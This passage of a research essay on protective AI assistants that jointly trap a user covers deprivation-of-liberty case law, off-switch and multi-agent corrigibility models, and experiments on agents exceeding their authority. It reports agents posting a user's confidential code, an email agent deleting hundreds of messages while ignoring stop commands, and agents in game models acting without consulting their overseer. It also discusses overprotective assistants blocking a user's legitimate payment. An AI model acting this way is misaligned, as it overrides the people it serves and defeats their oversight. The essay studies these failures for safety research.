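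The second case concerned a man known as E, who lost. The summary of the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. E and Another* (2007) describes an order that had much in common with the others. E wore an electronic tag and reported to a monitoring company every day. He needed Home Office permission for most visitors, the police could search his home at any time, and he had no internet access. But his curfew lasted 12 hours, he spent it at home with his wife and children, and during the day he could go wherever he liked. He took his older children to school and went to the mosque.

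| Case | Where he had to live | Hours indoors each day | Contact with others | Deprivation of liberty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzzardi on Asinara | Part of a prison island | 9 | Mostly family, police and others under supervision | Yes |
| De Tommaso | His home town | 8 | Largely free by day | No |
| JJ and five others | A specified address | 18 | Closely restricted | Yes |
| E | His own home | 12 | Family at home, largely free by day | No |

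Guzzardi and the six men were cut off from ordinary life for most of the day, Guzzardi by the small area he was kept in and the six men by a long curfew. The number of restrictions doesn't explain the courts' decisions, and neither does the length of the curfew, since Guzzardi's was shorter than E's. In E's case Lord Bingham called confinement the "core element". Other restrictions can make confinement worse, but they can't turn confinement that is too mild into a deprivation of liberty.

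In JJ's case Lord Bingham also compared the measures with the life the person would otherwise have lived. A soldier under light arrest who still performs his usual duties has lost little, but the same measure could be a deprivation of liberty for a civilian.

### A short test for people in care

Article 5 also protects people who live in care homes or other supervised housing and lack the mental capacity to decide where to live. If their care deprives them of liberty, the law requires an authorisation procedure and access to a court. In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether three people, known as P, MIG and MEG, were deprived of their liberty. Lady Hale wanted to avoid examining every such person's living arrangements in minute detail. The majority adopted a two-part "acid test" based on whether the person was under "continuous supervision and control"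 and was "not free to leave".

A care-home manager could usually answer both questions from the daily routine. The majority also wanted regular independent reviews for people who couldn't easily speak up for themselves, and anyone who met the test received them.

A great many people did. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* reports that referrals rose from about 13,700 to 332,455 a year. The backlog exceeded 123,000, more than four months' worth of referrals, so many people did not get the prompt review the test entitled them to. Full compliance would have cost an estimated £2.2 billion a year.

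### Why the Supreme Court abandoned it

On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, which had used supervision and freedom to leave as an acid test for deprivation of liberty. The court's summary of the judgment, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), explains that the European Court of Human Rights had never used such a test. Supervision and freedom to leave remain relevant, but the decision must take account of all the factors, including the type of measures, how long they last, their effects and how they are carried out. In a borderline case, it helps to ask how closely the situation resembles confinement in a prison cell.

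The Court said that the short test had left out several relevant factors. One was how normal the setting is, since living in one's own home differs from living in a locked ward. Another was whether anyone is preventing the person from leaving. If a person's disability prevents her from leaving, or even from wanting to, her carers are not necessarily depriving her of her liberty. The purpose of a measure also counts, though it is not decisive on its own.

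*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) describes how the justices applied this to the people in the original case. MIG lived in an ordinary home with a carer's support. MEG lived in a small NHS home, where she took tranquillisers and staff sometimes restrained her. In 2014 the Court held that both were deprived of their liberty. Twelve years later it held that neither had been, because their lives were as normal as possible and they seemed happy. It did not decide whether P, the third person in the case, had been deprived of liberty.

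The justices also rejected the policy reason for the short test, which was to guarantee people independent reviews. They understood that aim but thought it was a bad reason to stretch the meaning of "deprivation of liberty". Lawmakers can provide reviews to more people directly, but until they do, people outside the narrower definition may lose a safeguard.

The ruling took effect at once. Cornerstone Barristers' *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), a note for judges issued the same day, said they could no longer follow *Cheshire West*.

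### Contentment as consent

The most disputed part of the ruling concerns consent. Under the usual reading of *Cheshire West*, a person without the legal capacity to decide about her care could not validly consent to confinement. The Supreme Court now holds that if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can show whether she is happy with them, her contentment can count as consent, in which case her confinement is not a deprivation of liberty. Her consent can even be tacit if she has had a realistic opportunity to object and hasn't.

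Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about what she feels. Her compliance also carries less weight if she is taking sedatives that could suppress objections. If she makes clear that she doesn't accept her confinement, it will usually count as a deprivation of liberty, even though she lacks legal capacity.

The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had argued in court that someone who lacks the capacity to agree to particular care arrangements cannot validly consent to them. They also warned the justices against deciding the issue without the facts of an actual person's case. *Deprivation of liberty test recast* (Chapman and Salman) reports that the disability charity Scope called the ruling "a major blow to the rights of disabled people". *The Discipline of Reasons* (Wells, 2026) suggests that the Court arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee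 against detention except by the law of the land.

The charities have a strong case. Someone who has lived under close supervision for years may seem content because she no longer expects anything else. Her carers are often best placed to judge her mood, but they also run the arrangements she would be objecting to. If they wrongly conclude that she is happy, she may lose the independent review that could have caught the mistake.

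The Court answered that people in care have other protections, including external reviews and audits, and that it is disrespectful to ignore the views of everyone with impaired capacity because some cannot express any. It also worried about intrusive assessments of people who are content where they are. Much will depend on how willing care staff are to report doubts that a resident is content.

Assistants can also misread objections by treating agitation as a symptom, as Doreen's son did. Under the 2026 ruling, a person's objection must count as evidence about the restriction even if she lacks capacity. Silence is also less informative in Doreen's case than in a care home. She didn't know the call filter was blocking the bank, so she didn't complain about it.

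### What a test for assistants could look like

A test for assistants might require human review whenever two of them restrict the same person at once and she can't lift either restriction herself. Software with access to a list of current restrictions could apply this test instantly. It would have flagged Doreen's case at 12:05, when her car wouldn't start while the bank was still holding her payment.

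The same rule would flag a teenager with a screen-time limit and a blocked purchase, who probably needs no help. It would also have missed the most important combination in Doreen's morning, the hold and the call filter, because she could in theory have switched the filter off.

A test that weighs all the factors would handle both cases better. A reviewer could ask how long the restrictions had lasted, what Doreen stood to lose, which alternatives remained and whether she knew about them. But somebody would have to gather these facts. Lord Bingham's comparison with the life a person would otherwise be living would be especially hard to make, because neither the bank nor the carmaker knew about the deposit due at five o'clock.

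In care law, a restriction's protective purpose can help to show that it is not a deprivation of liberty. Every one of Doreen's assistants had a protective purpose, so a test that gave this factor much weight would excuse almost any combination of restrictions.

The results of such a test are also hard to predict. The European judges split eleven to seven over Guzzardi, and the British judges three to two over JJ. In E's case, the trial judge found a deprivation of liberty and two higher courts disagreed. The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *A fundamental change to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026), expects the 2026 ruling to give professionals more discretion, at the risk of weaker safeguards and inconsistent decisions. An AI model might well apply the factors more consistently than a panel of judges, but it would need the same facts. Its developers would also have trouble checking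 its answers, because senior judges disagree on the standard.

The two kinds of test can work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short test flags 20,000 people a month, of whom 200 are seriously stuck, and that reviewers have time for 5,000. If they choose cases at random, they will reach about 50 of the stuck people. If a rough score for duration and likely loss puts three-quarters of the stuck people among the first 5,000, they will reach 150. The score doesn't have to be right about each person, because a reviewer still decides. The flag would mean only that someone should look at the case, not that anyone had been coerced, which avoids the Supreme Court's objection to stretching a definition to secure a review.

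Guzzardi's move to the town of Force suggests that a reviewer may not need to lift every restriction. Changing one element ended his deprivation of liberty, even though the curfew and supervision continued. In Doreen's case, letting the bank's call through the filter would have been enough, and the bank could have kept its check.

### No common defendant

Doreen would almost certainly lose a claim under Article 5, which protects physical liberty. Losing the use of her money and telephone for a day was serious, but she could still leave her house and walk to the bus.

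Even with a stronger claim, Doreen would have trouble finding one defendant who was responsible for all her restrictions. In each of these cases, a state answered for the restrictions. An Italian court had put Guzzardi's into one order, and the Home Secretary had done the same for JJ and E. Singapore's police restriction orders also put a person's restrictions into one order. A judge can consider everything in such an order together and, if it goes too far, cancel it or have the authority change it. Doreen would have to sue a bank, a phone maker, a watchmaker and a carmaker, and no court could order any one of them to answer for what the others did.

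Care law offers one possible way around this. Kelly and colleagues note that when a private party deprives someone of liberty, the state can be responsible if public officials know about it. Suppose a council arranges care for a man with dementia and learns that his smart lock, car and health monitor together keep him at home against his will. A court could then weigh the three devices together in a claim against the council, even if their makers had never dealt with one another.

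## Whether assistants that each defer to the user still defer as a group

Courts and regulators would need to intervene less if every assistant let the user overrule it. Researchers have studied such deference mathematically, mostly for one AI system and one person. Their results explain when an assistant has good reason to wait for the user's decision. They also suggest that protective assistants may be among the least likely to wait, and that two assistants that would each wait on their own may both stop waiting when they operate side by side.

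### Why an assistant would wait

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the choice as a game. An AI system is considering one action, and it has three moves:

1. Act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. Tell her what it proposes and wait. She then either allows the action or switches the system off.
3. Switch itself off, so that nothing happens.

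The system's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose a fraud detector is deciding whether to block a payment. It estimates a 60 percent chance that blocking would save the customer £1,000 from a scammer, and a 40 percent chance that it would cost her £1,000 because the payment is genuine and urgent. Blocking without asking is worth £200 on average (0.6 × £1,000 − 0.4 × £1,000), and doing nothing is worth £0. If the customer knows which case it is and answers sensibly, asking her is worth £600 on average, because she allows the block when it would help and refuses it when it would hurt. So the detector should ask, even though blocking is probably right by its own estimate.

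Asking her helps only if her answer is informative. If she answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth £100, and the detector would do better to block. Here, asking is better than blocking only if she is right more than 60 percent of the time, which is how often the detector would be right if it always blocked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

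### The threshold for deferring

Real people make mistakes, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how much doubt about a person it takes before a system stops deferring to her. Their condition uses three quantities. The expected benefit of the action is μ, and the system's uncertainty about that benefit is σ, the standard deviation of a bell curve. The third, β, is how irrational the system assumes the person to be. At β = 0.5 she allows an action worth 1 unit to her about 88 percent of the time, and at β = 2 only 62 percent of the time. The system waits when

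|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

The system acts without asking if μ is above this limit, and drops the action without asking if μ is below the corresponding negative limit.

For an action with μ = 1.5 and σ = 2, the limit is 4 / 1 = 4 if the assistant assumes β = 0.5, so it waits. If it assumes β = 2, the limit is 4 / 4 = 1, so it acts. The two cases differ only in the assistant's opinion of the user.

This is awkward for protective assistants, which are meant to help people who may be deceived, ill, exhausted or very young. The more an assistant doubts the user's judgement, the higher its estimate of β and the less it defers, so it defers least to the users it thinks most need protection. Doreen's fast pulse and the open front door could both have raised an assistant's estimate of β.

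Overconfidence has the same effect as doubt about the user. An assistant that counts related signals as independent evidence, as Peter's five objects did, underestimates σ. With β at 0.5, reducing σ from 2 to 1 lowers the limit from 4 to 1, and the assistant again acts without asking.

The formula assumes a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the single-agent game without them. The exact limit is therefore a poor guide to setting up a real product, but the example shows how much can depend on an assumption about the user that she never sees.

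### When an assistant is right to doubt the user

Sometimes an assistant shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Singapore's scam victims fall between these two cases, because they may reason well from false beliefs.

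Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that correctly infers what she wants from her orders can always do better than one that simply obeys. In the long run, the more irrational she is, the more the robot gains by sometimes disobeying. But this assumes that the robot knows which things she might care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of them obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included things she didn't care about erred towards obedience and still did well.

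Doreen's bank was missing this kind of information. A model of a customer that includes her savings but not her sister's deadline will make an urgent transfer look like a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest a check for such gaps. The robot obeys a person's first several orders, ten in their simulations. For each order, it records whether its own model would have led it to obey if it had seen only that one. If it would not have obeyed nearly all of them, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. A bank could similarly check how many of the payments it held turned out to be genuine, though it could hardly release every suspicious payment while it learned.

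The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person. In one example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the assistant knows whether the code was written for an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which system she has. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, while running old code on the new system does little harm. The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code.

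Information was similarly split between Doreen and her bank. The bank knew what made the payment look suspicious, and she knew her sister. Garber and colleagues show that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. A bank that fully explained its suspicions could therefore leave the choice to a rational customer. Partial explanations are less reliable, because in some of their examples, giving the human more information, or letting the two sides exchange a limited message, makes the AI defer less often under the best joint strategy.

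### Two assistants

Agrawal and colleagues have two assistants choose at the same time whether to act, switch off or wait. An assistant is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is switched off. Their definition for the group uses a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of moves where neither assistant would gain by changing only its own move. The group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for both assistants to wait, and if there is no equilibrium in which either assistant would rather act or switch off than wait.

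Assistants that each defer to the user also defer as a group when their effects add, so that two actions together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Any action by the other assistant then adds the same amount to each of the first assistant's options, so it can't change which one is best. This holds for any number of assistants.

Otherwise, an assistant has to consider what its action would add to the other's. If the other is going to act anyway, this is the value of both actions together minus the value of the other's action alone. Agrawal and colleagues show that the assistant still waits only if this difference passes the single-agent test. For example, if σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5, so an assistant whose action has an expected benefit of 0.4 waits. If the two actions together add a bonus of 0.15, the expected contribution rises to 0.55, and the assistant acts without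 asking.

In their main example, a firm has two possible advertising campaigns, each run by its own AI agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so together they are worth 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ and β again equal to 1, 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5, so if the other agent were switched off, each would ask the manager. The table gives agent 1's expected payoff, followed by agent 2's.

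| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents plan to ask. Agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. Neither agent can then gain by switching alone, and this is the only equilibrium. Both agents expect less from it than if both had asked.

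An agent that asks gives the manager the option of running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, so it launches to prevent that. The threshold gives the same result. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Its expected contribution is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, only a fifth less than before. But the variance falls from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the threshold to 0.16, well below agent 1's expected contribution.

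Two protective assistants could get into the same position if they competed for one relative's attention. Suppose a health monitor and a home assistant can each alert Doreen's son, and two alerts would divide his attention as the campaigns divide the budget. Each system treats its own reading as reliable and the other's as misleading. If the health monitor asks Doreen first, she may refuse, and her son will then hear only the home assistant's alert about the open door. So the monitor alerts him without asking. The home assistant does the same, because if it asked and Doreen refused, her son would hear only from the monitor.

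Agrawal and colleagues say they found such failures with many other ways of combining effects and regard them as the norm, but they leave the supporting plots to a longer version. An earlier version of their paper uses a different example, in which two nations' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. Each side gets 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act, but a side whose system waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so well-designed systems may fail to defer because each expects the other to act.

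### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the assistants and the human all receive the same payoff, so they disagree only when their beliefs differ. A real bank also has its own losses to consider. Deference can fail even with shared payoffs, so it can also fail without them. The reassuring result about additive effects may not apply to real companies' products either, because those companies have their own interests.

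The other assumptions are harder to assess. Apart from the additive case, the analysis covers only two assistants. They choose simultaneously, can't communicate and don't learn from each other's behaviour, whereas real assistants often act one after another. Acting in turn could help if the first assistant showed that it was willing to wait. The analysis also considers only pure equilibria, in which no assistant chooses at random, and these don't exist for some beliefs. Finally, it assumes that all the assistants answer to one person, unlike Doreen's. Agrawal and colleagues expect several overseers to make matters worse.

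An earlier model suggests that a result for one assistant may not hold for two. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) also study two agents that can ask a human for guidance. They point out that agents with the same goal as the human can still come into conflict if they hold different beliefs about what she wants. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational, which is the opposite of what the single-agent threshold predicts.

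None of this explains Doreen's day very well. An assistant can pre-empt another only if it knows the other exists, and her assistants did not know about one another. Her bank did wait for her answer, but its question never reached her. In the model, every question reaches the person and asking has no downside, so it can show how assistants become unwilling to defer but not how a willing assistant can leave the user unable to answer.

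### Whether aligning each assistant is enough

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies run by AI managers trade more and more with each other and gradually use up the land, water and air that people need. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this could happen only if the individual managers were badly misaligned. He argued that if the managers could still obtain electricity and factories, a manager that served its shareholders would put the same effort into obtaining food for them, and would warn its board long before the shortage. Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting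 away from what the owner really wants.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and small shortfalls add up. A system that is right 99.99 percent of the time has almost no chance of being right a million times in a row. Similarly, if a person has five assistants, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake on any given day, independently of the others, she has only a 16 percent chance of getting through a year without a mistake (0.999 to the power of 1,825).

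Critch's other answer was that the boards fail to agree to slow down, even though every board would prefer that they all did. Each board tells its AI manager to check in less often because rival companies are moving faster. The manager may warn against this and then do as it is told. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but still thought that managers who knew of a much better course for their owners and didn't take it were very misaligned. He also argued that looking after people would cost a growing economy so little that competition wouldn't force companies to stop.

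Christiano's diagnosis fits the fraud detector at Doreen's bank, which works for the bank and so was never fully aligned with her. It doesn't fit her watch, which could not have determined why her pulse was high. Critch's explanation doesn't fit her day closely either, because her assistants weren't competing. They lacked information that good intentions alone would not have supplied.

Part of the dispute is about what an assistant should be aligned with. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an individual can be perfectly aligned with a specification of desired behaviour and still take part in collective harm. Doreen's filter is an example, since it did exactly what its settings required. But Christiano could reply that an assistant aligned with Doreen herself would have let the bank's call through.

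Experiments have not settled the question. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) both find that good behaviour in single agents does not automatically carry over to teams. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses such results to argue that alignment does not compose, but concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Christiano's view could therefore still be right, but it is hard to test, because someone can always blame a bad joint outcome on an imperfection in one of the agents.

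### Whether a personal representative would help

One way to act on Christiano's view is to give everyone an AI representative aligned with them personally. Doreen's could have rung the bank, found the filter and explained about the flat. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) considers this idea as an answer to a larger problem, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking.

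Kulveit thinks representatives would help somewhat but would not be enough, for two reasons. First, companies and governments would have them too, and could pay for more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but she might still outwit them because they are human. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to a much stronger corporate one. Second, a company's AI systems could easily share information and strategy, while millions of personal representatives with different goals would struggle to act together. Kulveit thinks people also need institutions, perhaps a state, designed to preserve their power to act.

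These arguments apply less to Doreen's problem than to the larger one. She and her bank both wanted a genuine payment to go through, and her representative could have told the bank that its calls were not arriving without having to outwit anyone. The arguments matter more if the bank wants to keep a profitable but excessive check, or if she has to appeal a decision it has already made. In either case, a representative can argue for her but has no authority to release the money.

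### What an assistant would need to see and do

For Christiano's view to hold in a case like Doreen's, each assistant would need more than good intentions. It would have to see:

- which other restrictions are in force, and whether they block the alternatives that make its own restriction tolerable
- what the user is trying to do and when she needs to have done it
- whether its question has reached her
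- whether its evidence comes from the same source as another assistant's alarm

The additive-plus-bonus example shows why knowing about other restrictions matters. Suppose a bank's software imposes a hold without asking the customer if it expects the hold to be worth more than 0.5 to her. It estimates the value at 0.6, so it doesn't ask. It then learns that her phone's call filter is rejecting the bank's calls, and that combining the two measures makes them worse for her by 0.3. The hold's expected contribution falls to 0.3, so the software asks her first. If the combination were worse by 1.2, the contribution would be −0.6 and the software would not impose the hold. An assistant that doesn't know about the filter will use 0.6 in every case, however well aligned it is.

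It would also need permission to act on what it saw. The bank's software would need to be allowed to ask its question in the app when calls fail, and to release the payment on a good answer. The car would need some way to tell the bank that Doreen couldn't reach the branch. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses an AI whose goal is to preserve people's power to reach their own goals. It finds that such an AI would ask for confirmation where human error is a risk, and would make binding commitments about its own behaviour because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. If the bank had promised to release the payment within ten minutes of a successful check, Doreen could have decided at 9:10 whether to wait or find another way to pay.

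These requirements would take away some of the user's privacy, and a scammer could exploit a promise of quick release. Other companies would also have to supply the information and accept the messages, which no single maker can arrange by improving its own product. If "aligned" means only that an assistant tries to help its user with what it knows, five aligned assistants can still trap her. If it also means that the assistants can see and resolve one another's restrictions, Christiano is probably right about Doreen's case, but only because aligning each assistant would then include coordinating all five.

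## Experiments on giving authority to users or to a coordinating agent

A protective assistant will eventually restrict someone wrongly, and somebody then needs the authority to overrule it. Singapore gives that authority to the police. The other obvious candidates are the user and a coordinating agent, and researchers tested parts of both ideas in 2026. There seems to be no published experiment in which one person was asked to lift restrictions that several unrelated companies' products had placed on her, so the evidence comes from related problems.

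### Users who write their own rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who don't work in software to supervise a simulated AI agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

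Some participants approved or refused every action. Others decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, including all seven excess ones. The rest set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Had an AI reviewer | Wrote their own rules |
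|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions from the agent | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excess actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent asked, and then they usually said yes. They themselves approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead.

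Their approval rate was high partly because anyone who objected strongly could choose "never" and would not be asked about that kind of action again. But this can't explain the lower figure for blocking, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from people who approved each action was statistically reliable. The three designs also differed in ways other than who wrote the rules.

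The participants may not have been making mistakes. All 31 rule-writers who were asked whether the agent should ring the airport about a flight agreed, although the call went beyond the agent's task. People in charge of their own affairs may well accept a suggestion they hadn't thought of. It is a clearer sign of trouble that some rule-writers approved actions they had said, before the day began, the agent should never take. The agent asked about 56 such actions, and they approved 24. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so they had little time to change their minds. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, which suggests that the feeling is a poor guide to how much protection a design gives.

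Yan tested permission for an agent to act, not the power to cancel a restriction. If the same habit carried over, a customer might often agree to a hold she didn't need when her bank asked, "Shall we hold this payment to keep you safe?"

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Giving users authority over an agent does little if the agent ignores it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 test tasks developed from 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had asked. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts some of the user's confidential code there under the user's name.

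Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The best combination of model, effort and framework did so in 10.5 percent of runs and the worst in 26.6 percent. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent).

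Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That probably overstates the risk in everyday use, because every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped. The test environment also left each forbidden action technically possible, so the 19.2 percent rate measures how often agents overstep limits that exist only in words. A technical lock could have prevented many of these failures.

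Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not. This is a correlation. The simulated user also always replied, showed no fatigue and refused every excess action the agent proposed. Yan's human participants were much more accommodating, so consulting a real user might help less.

### Having the right to override and being able to use it

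In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent that was managing her email. She had tried it on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She had told it to confirm before acting. But the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working record, and it lost her instruction in the process, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

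The agent began deleting emails. Yue repeatedly told it to stop, but her messages had no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and stop it there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but this gave little assurance because it had just lost an instruction.

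Nobody disputed Yue's right to stop the agent. She was also an expert, she knew which system was at fault, and the computer was close enough to run to. A user with several assistants may have none of these advantages. Suppose that user has a 90 percent chance of finding and lifting any one restriction in time, independently of the others. With five restrictions, the chance of lifting them all in time is 59 percent (0.9⁵).

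Intervening also takes more mental effort when several systems are connected. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) sorts the ways a person can intervene in an AI system into six levels of difficulty. The easiest is briefly pausing one system, and the hardest is adjusting several connected systems while watching for side effects among them, as Doreen would have had to do. Herrmann derived the levels from psychological theory and did not test them on users.

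A stop button also leaves open what happens to actions already under way. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and pointed out that an agent might abort at once, finish its current step or undo what it has done. Dealing with actions already under way is harder when separate companies run the agents. If Doreen had persuaded the bank to release her payment at noon, her son would still have had the alert about her pulse.

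One lesson from Yue's case is to enforce limits outside the agent's conversation. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of ten people with AI companions they had built or modified themselves, found that users tended to set up enforced limits only after something went wrong. One participant restricted an agent to read-only access after it had damaged some files. The study recommends that such software store a refusal as a configured rule, so that the refusal doesn't depend on the agent's continued cooperation.

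### Putting one agent in charge of a team

If a user can't manage several overrides at once, a coordinator might do it for her. *Aligning AI Teams*, by Siddarth Srinivasan of Harvard and three colleagues, compares single agents with teams that assign responsibility for safety in different ways. All the agents were Claude models, and all members of a team used the same model.

In the main task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict because treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

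Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With three of the five models, the teams' software caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. With the other two, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points. The researchers attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, and less likely to try to fix it if they saw that it was missing cases.

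Across all five models, a single agent's software caught 24.1 points more cases than a team's. Among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap was only 3.9 points. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including mutual review, a group chat, making every programmer personally responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The most effective single change was naming one programmer safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code. Combining the lead with a written safety specification worked even better.

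In the sepsis task, a system scores as safer the more patients it treats, so software that treated everybody would get a perfect safety score. The experiment therefore shows that a safety lead can make a team more protective, but Doreen's assistants were already too protective. Her coordinator would have to be responsible for the harm that restrictions do, and none of the leads in these experiments had that responsibility.

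### One agent per user or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which users shared something scarce: a computing budget, a software release queue, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Either each user had their own agent, or one coordinator served them all.

The coordinator usually did better than separate agents. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result on the computing budget, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. In the software queue, separate agents achieved 81 percent and the coordinator 92 percent. At the clinic, when the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, separate agents met the needs of both that patient and the patient who had to make way in 70 percent of cases, and the coordinator did so in 85 percent.

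The group orders and bookings most resemble Doreen's missed calls. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, in some cases for a safety reason such as needing to eat early because of medication. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the separate agents. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message was in its working context only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it placed the order.

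Appointing a lead to place the orders barely helped. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 47 percent succeeded with a lead and 46 percent with no change. A rule that blocked checkout until agents had read all their messages helped much more, with 73 percent succeeding.

A lead can even lower a team's score. The table shows the change in each task's score, in percentage points, compared with a team without a lead. The tasks are scored differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

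| Task | Lead alone | Lead and written guidance | One agent instead of a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis software, average of five models | +26.4 | +31.8 | +24.1 |
| News recommender that should avoid misinformation, average of five models | +1.5 | +8.5 | +12.4 |
| Hardest software queue, Claude Opus 5 | −27 | +30 | +14 |
| Hardest software queue, Claude Sonnet 5 | −11 | +41 | +24 |

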